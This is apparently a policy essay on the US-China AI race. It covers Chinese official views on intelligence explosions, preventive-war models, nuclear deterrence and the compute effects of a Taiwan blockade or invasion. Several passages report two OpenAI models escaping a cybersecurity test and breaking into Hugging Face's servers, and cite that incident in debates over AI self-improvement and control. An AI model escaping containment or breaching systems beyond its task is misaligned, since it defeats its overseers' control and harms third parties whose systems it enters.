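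China's AI companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's destination. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post suggests that these companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. We can't infer the Politburo's beliefs from these companies' goals, just as we can't infer the US president's beliefs from OpenAI's goals.

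The strongest evidence of official change comes from the party's own publications. In June 2026 an article in the party journal Red Flag Manuscripts, *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?* (2026), insisted that AI was a tool, not a mysterious "digital life", and that confusion on this point could cause strategic misjudgement. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Zhong (2026) wrote in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion on 16 November.

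Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls the November warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Other prominent figures still put development first. Around the start of December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears about AI were no reason to restrict its progress. sia.ru's *Chinese Experts See No Need to Slow AI Development* reports that he would limit only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals.

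The view that China is not racing therefore still fits its published plans and spending. The newer evidence shows that party writers know about the idea of an intelligence explosion and regard it mainly as a danger, but not that China has decided to try to reach one first.

This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he can't see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be. Second, a government that wanted to race but lacked the chips would look much like one that didn't want to race, since both would promote adoption and efficient models. The June article in Red Flag Manuscripts concedes that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, and expresses hope for a path that doesn't depend on accumulating computing power. If China obtained many more chips and still gave them mostly to ordinary users, that would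 be much better evidence that it didn't want to race.

### What could change leaders' minds quickly

Beliefs about rare events can change a lot on little evidence. Suppose leaders see a 5% chance that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They then receive an intelligence report that would be ten times as likely if this were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, their estimate should rise to about 34%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to about 84%. This whole shift could happen within a week, even if the technology had not changed.

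A laboratory's announcement has already had a similar effect on investors. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Many concluded that China had caught up, but almost two years later China's best models are still about six months behind the best American ones.

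Politicians can react just as fast to an unchecked claim. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed that he and the company's AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, soon wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". A member of Congress then demanded an urgent pause in advanced AI development, although the proof was still unverified.

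An intelligence report would be harder for outsiders to notice and for leaders to check. The June memorandum should produce more such reports, because Trump told the agencies to look for foreign AI that threatens American security. They might learn that a Chinese company had moved thousands of chips from serving customers to internal research. The company could be starting rapid self-improvement or preparing an ordinary new product. Washington may also learn about American progress before Beijing does, since some developers will show officials their new models up to a month early.

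After AI incidents, a leader who comes to expect an intelligence explosion may fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival, and that fear could favour negotiation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong called for tighter controls on AI agents rather than a race. In November Fang Binxing, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, cited OpenAI's escaped agents when he proposed that AI should be allowed to improve itself but never to approve its own upgrades (Xiao 2026, *How Should We Set Boundaries for AI Agents?*).

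### Why a mistaken belief can still alarm a rival

If Washington wrongly concluded that an intelligence explosion was near, it might hide its research, reserve chips for its leading laboratories and stop sales to China. Beijing would then have less compute and less information, and would have to guess why Washington had acted. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into racing even if it isn't doing so now.

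Chinese writers already suspect that American warnings about AI are part of a plan to hold China back. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. He also called for tighter chip controls and for action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War manual for containing China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026).

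Ambiguous official language can do the same. Chinese planners who read Trump's promise of a "decisive and enduring" advantage can't know whether he means better software for American soldiers or permanent dominance, and their job gives them a reason to assume the second. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu Xiaoqiang, head of a research institute linked to China's intelligence services, urged leaders in November to prepare for the worst case. Rong and Hu had already warned that inexperience with AGI would make it easy to overestimate an adversary.

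Each side can also mistake its own fears, repeated by the other side, for new evidence. In September, Chinese state media repeated an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Zhong's article likewise relied on OpenAI's disclosure and on warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. An American analyst who took growing Chinese alarm as a sign that Beijing had discovered something would be counting the same Western evidence twice. In the earlier example, a second report that only repeated the first should leave the estimate at 34%, but leaders who thought the second report was independent would raise the estimate to 84%.

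Denials would do little to calm such fears, because a government that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to deny it. Actions that would hurt the government if it were lying are more convincing. As long as Washington sells advanced chips to China, Beijing has some evidence that American leaders don't think the decisive months have begun. But if the sales suddenly stopped, Beijing could conclude that those leaders had changed their minds, even if the real cause was a trade dispute.

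## When does fear of falling behind make a state attack?

A government that expects a rival's AI to overtake its own can build faster, steal the rival's models, offer concessions, or hope its forecast is wrong instead of going to war. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway.

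Part of his answer is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater power later. It may offer generous terms and mean them, but no court will enforce them once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This would be a preventive war, whereas a pre-emptive war responds to an attack believed to be imminent. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the shift is big enough, nothing the rising state could hand over today would make up for what the declining state expects to lose later. War can then break out even if neither government is mistaken about anything.

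### The arithmetic of a preventive war

A small model shows how this works. Two states want control of something worth 1 unit a year, such as political influence in East Asia, and a war would settle for good who gets it. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p1, but from next year on only with probability p2. It values each year at d times the year before, and fighting costs it C, paid once. It attacks if:

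p1/(1 − d) − C > 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − C)

The left side is the value of fighting now. Controlling the stake forever is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), or 10 units if d is 0.9. The state multiplies that by its chance of winning and subtracts the cost of the war.

The right side is the most the declining state can get from peace. The 1 is this year's entire stake, which is the most the rising state could give up to avoid a war. From next year on, the declining state can get only what it would expect to gain, on balance, by fighting at worse odds. If it would expect a net loss from a war then, its threat to fight would be empty and it would get nothing, which is why there is a zero.

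Suppose the state has an even chance of winning now (p1 = 0.5), d is 0.9 and war reduces its payoff by 2 units, or two years' worth of the stake. Fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The state therefore attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 42% next year. A drop of about eight percentage points is enough because it is permanent and the rival can compensate for it only once.

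Raising the cost of war from zero to just under 4 lowers the threshold only from 44% to 40%, because a higher cost makes war less attractive today but also weakens the threat of war next year. Once the cost exceeds 4, the state never attacks, however far it expects to fall, because fighting would be worth less than 1 unit and the rival can always offer 1.

Nuclear weapons could easily push the expected damage from war past that point. If a conventional war does 2 units of damage and nuclear escalation would add 100, a 2% risk of escalation doubles the expected damage to 4. The state would then have no reason to attack, even if it expected to lose every later war.

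The model also implies that a state that fears falling behind is most likely to attack while it is still ahead. If war costs 2, a state with a 90% chance of winning will fight to prevent a fall of little more than three points, while a state with a 30% chance will not attack at all. Even if war costs just under 8, the stronger state will fight to prevent a fall of about ten points. It already commands most of the stake, so a weak rival has little left to offer it.

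### Why the speed of the decline matters

The same total decline is much less dangerous if it happens slowly. Suppose the state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%. With the other numbers as before, the state will tolerate a drop of up to eight points a year. It attacks if the whole fall comes within a year. It also attacks if the fall is spread evenly over three years, because it would lose ten points in the first. If the fall takes four years, the state loses 7.5 points a year and never attacks, because the rival can compensate it for each loss. It still ends up just as weak.

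Estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would last run from a few months to several years. An explosion that took nine months could leave no time for compensation, while one that took five years might shift power just as far without making war worthwhile in any single year.

In the model, a state whose odds are certain to fall in five years does better to wait, because its odds next year will be as good as they are now. It attacks in the last year before the fall. A government that could foresee the date of its rival's breakthrough would therefore be most dangerous shortly before it, and fairly calm until then.

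### What the model leaves out

Several of the assumptions make war look rarer than it might be. The condition for attack covers only wars that no concession could prevent. It assumes that the rising state knows how frightened its rival is and would give up this year's entire stake to keep the peace. Real governments rarely offer so much. In Fearon's other main explanation for war, states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so a war can start even when an acceptable deal exists. Secret AI research would make hiding and bluffing easier.

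The rising state is also passive in the model. In reality, it might expect a preventive attack and pre-empt it by striking first. A government that wants a preventive war may prefer its rival to start it. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders in 1914 wanted to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Other assumptions make war look too attractive. In the model, victory removes the rival for good, but destroying data centres would only delay a country that can rebuild them. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, accepts this as roughly accurate for China but notes that private companies make many of the key American decisions. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that Washington could control and use an American company's AGI, which would give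 them less reason to fear it.

The model also measures a state's power only by its chance of winning a war. This is misleading for states with nuclear weapons, which can lose almost any conventional war and still make conquering them unacceptably dangerous.

### Do nuclear weapons limit what a state can lose?

Fearon took up this question thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability unless it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely.

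A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even the most capable AI system would have no real data for estimating the chance of success. The target could also add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by undersea drone or smuggled in.

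Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. In a conventional war between great powers, the stronger side used to win. A crisis between nuclear powers, he writes, is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it has the weaker army.

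In the model above, nuclear weapons limit the declining state's losses. Suppose they guarantee it a fixed share of the stake each year, no matter how far ahead the rival's AI gets. With the original numbers, a guaranteed share of about 22% is enough to make attacking pointless.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent, for example through better targeting in the early stages of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis than about a planned first strike.

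Leaders may not find his reasoning convincing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in his own chapter that a state would feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Even a false belief would be enough, because the state in the model would then calculate without the floor, as it did originally. Countries can reduce this danger by making their nuclear forces visibly harder to destroy, although Fearon notes that such measures also carry risks.

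### Four things leaders would have to believe

At RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash applied the theory of preventive war to AGI and identified four variables that affect the pressure to attack (*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes all four from the later version of the paper in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 430*).

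The expected shift in the balance of power is the fall from p1 to p2, and its size, speed and duration all matter. A rival that would pull ahead only slightly, or only until others copied its methods, is much less frightening than one that would stay far ahead. IAPS takes an extreme case as a premise for debate, in which China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, however, a government may feel that it has time to catch up.

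How well an attack works depends on what the attacker could destroy and how quickly the rival could recover. A strike might delay a rival by years if its progress relied on one enormous data centre, but would achieve very little if the work could move to other sites within weeks. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

A state considering an attack has to weigh possible retaliation and escalation as well as the expense of the operation. The risk of starting a general war would be greater if an effective attack meant hitting twenty sites instead of one. Covert sabotage would probably have less serious consequences for the attacker, at least while it remained covert.

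Finally, leaders have to think that conflict with the rival is more or less inevitable, or that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. This is built into the simple model, where the rising state always takes as much as it can, but in reality it depends on politics. An American intelligence explosion would leave Britain far behind too, but British leaders would hardly consider attacking the United States, because they don't expect it to use its power to threaten Britain's survival. Chinese leaders have much less reason for such confidence, especially when American politicians speak of lasting dominance.

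Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds would rise further if leaders also expected the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. An intelligence explosion that gave one state a decisive strategic advantage would meet all of these conditions.

They still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. In the extreme case they describe, leaders would have to believe that the shift was irreversible, that their enemies were bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war. If each belief had an independent one-in-three chance of taking hold, all three would coincide in only one case in 27. But the beliefs are probably not independent. A government alarmed about AI may also assume the worst about its rival's intentions, which would make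 the combination more likely than one in 27.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, keeps another finding from the working paper. Burdette and Demelash compare three scenarios and judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the stronger state fights over a smaller decline and accepts greater losses. A state with a monopoly would also have seen what AGI could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would be acting on a forecast. If this is right, the United States may be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than China is to attack to stop the United States from getting one.

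This claim rests on argument rather than data, because no state has ever had AGI, and "low in absolute terms" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Still, the framework shows that a general fear of AI is not enough to cause a war, because leaders must also have a target they can destroy and expect losses they can accept.

Clark argues that leaders who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but are also the most likely to consider a preventive attack. He doubts that simply telling leaders, as he says most people would recommend, fully solves the problem. It may help if advisers explain the limits of an attack and the dangers of escalation together with the promise of the technology.

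### Attacks short of war

A state that rejects invasion or missile strikes can still try to slow its rival down. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies such responses, drawing on nuclear proliferation and earlier shifts of power between states. It covers a state whose rival is about to win the race and a state that has won and wants to keep its lead.

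Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that attackers could target laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, or people such as researchers and investors. They could use missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats and psychological warfare. States have used or considered nearly all of these against nuclear programmes.

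Smaller attacks, such as sabotage, might reduce the risk of a larger war. In the model, the state fights if its chance of winning will drop from 50% to 20% in a year, but not if the drop takes four years. Sabotage that slowed the rival by that much would remove the incentive to go to war. It would also invite retaliation, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a bigger attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any rival project that seeks AI dominance. It depends on sabotage reducing the risk of war more than it increases it.

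Mueller stresses that a motive alone does not produce an attack. Deterrence must also fail, which means leaders must decide that force would be better than the alternatives. He adds that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and count on its own industry to put them to better use. An attack would then destroy something that Beijing hoped to benefit from. Waiting would suit a country that expected to catch up later, but it would be reckless for one that expected the first AGI to end the competition.

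*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to come through the transition safely whoever leads it. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. In the model, a resilient industry makes an attack less effective, which should discourage China from attacking. Better defences would raise America's chances in a later war, so Washington would have less reason to attack first. But if the defences made China feel weaker, they could increase the pressure on Beijing to attack.

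### How the race can create the danger

The preventive-war model assumes that a shift in power is already coming. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask why two countries would produce such a shift if both could see the risks. In their game, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller one, B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which accounts for loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

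If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Each country is then better off accelerating, whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and a country that holds back alone comes first only a quarter of the time. The left side is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate and expect 5 each, although they would expect 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leaves both players worse off.

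If the shared damage is 3, holding back becomes a country's best choice if its rival also holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because the damage will happen anyway and it may at least come first. So leaders who agree that AI is dangerous could still race if they don't trust each other.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it. In the version where each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain as leaders come to believe that AGI is close. With a shared cost of 1 and a 5% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as its payoff per round is about 0.05 higher than the payoff from breaking away. If the chance is 50%, the required difference rises to 1.

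The model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and that AGI will certainly arrive. It gives no reward for following closely behind, which Mueller thinks may be China's plan. Most importantly for the risk of war, neither country in the model can attack the other.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. The paper then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and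 the spread of dangerous systems.

Repeated play can support restraint in the RAND racing game but makes competition worse in Root's. In both studies, a danger shared by both sides is the best basis for cooperation. Neither can show how likely a race or a strike is, because the results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose and would change if leaders in Washington and Beijing valued the outcomes differently.

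### Does uncertainty make an attack more likely?

RAND's typology suggests that uncertainty about AGI could push leaders either way. They might attack because they cannot rule out a catastrophe, or they might refuse to start a war over a danger of unknown size and timing. The preventive-war model can show which effect is stronger if the state's decline is treated as possible rather than certain. In this version, there is some chance that the rival's AI succeeds and cuts the state's odds of winning from 50% to 10% next year. Otherwise, nothing changes.

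| Cost of war, in years' worth of the stake | If decline is certain, the state attacks when next year's odds will be below | If collapse is only possible, the state attacks when its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 17% |
| 2 | 42% | 26% |
| 3 | 41% | 44% |
| 3.5 | 41% | 63% |
| 4 or more | never attacks | never attacks |

When the decline is certain, the cost of war hardly affects whether leaders attack until that cost reaches 4. If the decline is only possible, the war might turn out to be unnecessary, so each increase in cost means that leaders need to be much surer of the decline before they attack.

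The available evidence can change quickly. In the earlier example of how beliefs shift, one alarming intelligence report raised leaders' estimate that a rival's AI was improving itself from 5% to 34%. If they thought this self-improvement would cause the collapse described here, and war cost 2 units, they would attack after that report. If war cost 3, they would wait for a second report, which would raise their estimate to 84%.

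Uncertainty about timing can keep the peace for years. A government that saw a 10% chance of collapse each year would never attack, because that risk is below the 26% threshold, although the chance of collapse within ten years would be about 65%. A forecast of AGI "some time in the next decade" may therefore create little pressure for war, while a forecast of "probably this year" creates a great deal, even if the total risk to the state is the same.

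Leaders who expect good intelligence to give them a year's warning of a breakthrough can wait, because they could still attack after it with the same odds of success. But the risk of attack would then be highest when the warning came. Leaders who expect no warning have to decide earlier and on weaker evidence, so they are more likely to fight over a breakthrough that would never have happened. Neither government can count on a clear signal, because outsiders may be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress.

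Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how far the other has got. She suggests that faster and more open development might be safer, because it would end the guessing sooner. Openness would help leaders avoid a war based on a mistake. Speed is harder to defend, because a faster shift leaves less time for concessions and makes a preventive war more attractive even to leaders who understand exactly what is happening. Brundage objects that speed also encourages companies and governments to neglect safety, and that competition may make them more secretive.

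Uncertainty about whether an attack would work usually favours waiting. Fearon points out that AI-driven cyber operations could leave commanders unsure whether an enemy had already penetrated their own systems. He thinks this might slightly favour peace if it affected both sides, because neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work. Leaders may still take the gamble if they think their position is about to collapse, as Japan's did in 1941. The danger would be greatest if leaders were confident that an attack would work but deeply uncertain about what would happen without one.

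## Would taking or blockading Taiwan give China an advantage in compute?

China could interrupt the supply of AI chips by attacking or isolating Taiwan, without striking American territory. It could try to seize the factories and run them itself, or it could just stop production or shipments so that American companies get few new chips. Seizure would gain China more if it succeeded, but the factories would probably stop working under Chinese control. Cutting off the supply is much more likely to succeed and would shrink the American lead in compute, but on current figures China would need years to overtake the United States.

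### Why captured factories might produce little

Chinese forces would have to capture the fabs in working order, and fabs are fragile. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection* reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could stop the supply of new iPhones for three years. China would have good reason to spare the factories, but it couldn't control where every missile landed.

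Taiwan or the United States might also disable TSMC's fabs on purpose. Fortune (2023) describes a War College proposal to destroy them in a scorched-earth defence. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that such a threat would deter an invasion, because Beijing cares far more about the island than about its industry. Destroying the fabs would also wreck Taiwan's economy, give Beijing a propaganda victory and leave Washington with less reason to launch a counter-offensive. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an American policy of destroying TSMC would make Taiwanese people distrust the United States and weaken their will to resist.

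Yadav and Reason consider quiet sabotage more credible. Saboteurs could spoil the photomasks or damage a few lithography machines and leave the buildings standing. Those machines need so much attention that they might not run properly for even a day without trained staff. A former head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau seemed to prefer this approach, saying that China might get the golden hen but would not get any golden eggs.

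China would need the engineers as well as the machines. According to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a good part of TSMC's edge reportedly lies in its engineering talent and in what a small number of people know. Yadav and Reason think a mass evacuation is unlikely, because someone would have to work out in advance which people were irreplaceable and persuade them to leave. But engineers who stayed could refuse to work, or work badly.

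A captured fab would depend on foreign suppliers even if it were undamaged and fully staffed. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) calls the captured industry a "hollow prize" for this reason. ASML's EUV machines need Dutch parts and service, and the United States and its allies supply many other inputs that China can't replace. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* includes software support among these inputs. China would also need high-bandwidth memory from South Korean and American companies, and might end up with processors but no memory for them.

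Taking Taiwan would do more for China's compute if the embargo collapsed. Yadav and Reason expect governments to impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt they could sustain them, since sanctions would hurt everyone involved. That may be true of trade in general, but an embargo on chipmaking equipment needs only a few countries to cooperate, and the Netherlands already refuses to sell EUV machines to China. It would be surprising if the Dutch resumed sales and repairs after China took Taiwan by force.

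Beijing might avoid much of the damage by taking the island without a full invasion. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, think Xi would try to force Taiwan to submit through threats and limited violence, to capture much of its industry intact. They call one version the "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms maker that Nazi Germany took over. More fabs would survive such a takeover than an invasion, and more engineers would probably stay. But foreign suppliers could still cut off the fabs, and Collins and Erickson expect supply chains to suffer for years.

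Some people in China support seizing TSMC. McCallion cites a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China must seize the company if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Such sanctions would probably cover the machines and materials that TSMC needs to operate.

### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates run from under two years to two decades, mainly because they measure different things.

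| Estimate | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other chipmakers to catch up with TSMC | A report that the forum post cites without explaining its method |
| 3 years | Interruption to iPhone supplies after one missile strike | One expert's judgement |
| About 15 years | Time that world microprocessor output would stay at the level of the early 2000s | An informal argument about how long factories, tools and know-how take to replace |
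| At least 20 years | Time for the United States to stop depending on chips from Taiwan and China | An estimate that Tom's Hardware repeats |

The 20-month figure assumes that companies elsewhere can take over TSMC's role. The 15-year figure assumes that the world would also lose Taiwan's many smaller suppliers, on which foreign fabs depend. Neither figure is specific to AI chips, which might recover sooner than most. AI processors for the big American designers use only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity, and fabs outside Taiwan have a little under 10% of the world total. If phone and laptop makers gave up their share of production at those fabs, the fabs could in principle make most of the AI processors that American companies now buy.

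The United States couldn't quickly replace the chips made in Taiwan. Engineers would have to adapt each design to another manufacturer's process, and companies would have to build new packaging plants outside Taiwan. The American chip supply would probably fall very low in the first year and recover a good deal by the third.

### The balance after a year without Taiwan

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and would add 20 in the coming year, while China has 2 and would add 2. With no interruption, the United States goes from having 5 times as much compute as China to having 7.5 times as much, with 30 units against 4. Now suppose Taiwan's output stops, and the United States gets only a tenth of its planned additions while China gets half. They end the year with 12 and 3 units, so the United States has 4 times as much. Even if the United States added nothing and China added everything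 it had planned, the United States would still have 10 units to China's 4.

Published estimates can replace most of these made-up inputs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72% is in the United States and 10% in China, the United States starts with 14.4 million and China with 2 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at that rate, the world adds 30 million in a year, which is plausible given that Nvidia alone expected to make 23 million in 2026. The American share of those 30 million would be 21.6 million.

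China's additions are harder to estimate. Huawei is expected to produce about 0.9 million in 2026. If legal imports and smuggling bring in another 0.9 million, China adds 1.8 million and would keep half of that after losing its foreign supply. The shares that each country keeps are guesses, so the table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | American lead after a year, no interruption | American lead after a year, Taiwan stopped |
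|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps a tenth of its additions and China keeps half | 9.5 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| The United States keeps nothing | 9.5 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| The United States keeps 30% | 9.5 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| The United States keeps 60% | 9.5 to 1 | 9.4 to 1 |
| China keeps all its additions | 9.5 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| China also loses foreign memory, and Huawei makes only 0.23 million | 9.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
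| China starts with 4.8 million | 5.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

The most important factor is the share of its compute additions that the United States keeps. Keeping ten more percentage points raises the American lead by about 0.7, while ten more points of Chinese additions lower it by about 0.3. If the United States could keep around 60% of its additions, China would gain nothing relative to the United States from stopping Taiwan's output.

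The next most important factor is Huawei's access to foreign memory. If war cut off that supply and Huawei's stockpile ran out, its output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's, and after a year the American lead would have grown slightly from its initial 7.2 to 1.

The last row uses 4.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range, which starts at 1.8 million and has a central estimate of 2.8 million. This figure probably overstates what China would have in a war, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The US government could pressure the owners to end those rentals within days.

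In the first row, the United States ends the year with 46% of its planned compute and China with 76%. If λ in Ord's equation is 0.6, American AI research would run at about 63% of its planned pace and Chinese research at about 85%. If both countries had equal software and devoted all their chips to research, the United States would still do AI research 2.8 times as fast as China, compared with 3.9 times without the interruption.

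The effect also builds up slowly. After three months, the American lead would be 6.7 to 1 instead of 8.1 to 1. If both countries' planned additions grew 2.5-fold in the second year and each country still kept the same share of its additions, the lead after two years would be 4.3 to 1 instead of 10.8 to 1. China would overtake the United States only if the United States added no compute for more than three years while Chinese production grew 2.5-fold every year, and American companies would almost certainly have found other suppliers by then.

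A working TSMC under Chinese control would change these results. China would catch up within a year if it received about 63% of the chips that American companies had expected, on top of its own surviving production. But in that time it could overcome few of the obstacles to running captured fabs. China might gain compute faster by seizing finished chips awaiting shipment. The world adds about 2.5 million H100-equivalents a month, more than China's entire stock, and most of the processors pass through Taiwan. But companies would have strong reason to fly their stock out as a crisis developed, and retreating forces could easily destroy what was left.

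### Invasion, blockade, inspection or a bargain

China could act against Taiwan without invading. Its options differ in how quickly they would affect American compute supply and whether Beijing could reverse them.

| China's choice | How fast American supply falls | How easily China can reverse it | Likely effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Almost at once | Hardly at all, because fighting damages fabs and scatters their staff | Both countries lose new chips for a long time |
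| Blockade | Shipments stop within days, and production stops as fuel and materials run out | Fairly easily, if the fabs survive the shutdown | Both countries lose new chips while it lasts |
| Inspection regime | Gradually, at a pace Beijing chooses | Very easily | American customers face delays and selective refusals |
| Bargain over chip access | Little, if at all | Either side can stop sales, but neither can undo a transfer of know-how | China gains chips |

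A blockade could deny chips to the United States without destroying Taiwan's chip factories, which China also wants. Fortune cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion. It would also give both governments time to negotiate, though a naval incident during that time could start a war.

Under an inspection regime, China would require ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to submit to its customs checks. AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so inspectors would have to control air cargo to stop them. Beijing could then let phone chips through and hold up AI servers. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* quotes a scenario by the strategist Freymann in which China tightens its control in small steps, no supply chain breaks at first, and Washington has to decide whether to escalate. This makes an inspection regime the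 easiest coercive option to start. It could bring on a crisis earlier than a plan for invasion would, though the crisis would be easier to end.

China could also pressure Taiwan to get chips. The forum post suggests that China might impose a blockade or take some outlying islands, then offer restraint in exchange for looser export controls or even access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. On the figures above, such a deal would be very attractive to China. If Washington let China have a tenth of the chips that American companies would otherwise receive, the American lead after a year would be 5.7 to 1, the same as after a complete stoppage. But China would have 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.9 million, and it would have avoided a war.

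The forum post points out that American officials who don't expect AGI might not value this concession highly, and might even see it as opening a market. Officials who expected an intelligence explosion would be much more reluctant to make it. If the Chinese government wanted to bargain for chips, it would therefore do best to try before American officials came to expect that.

### Is the silicon shield becoming a target?

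The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it, because a war would cost everyone too much. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, estimates that a blockade would cost China about 7% of its economy and Taiwan nearly 40%.

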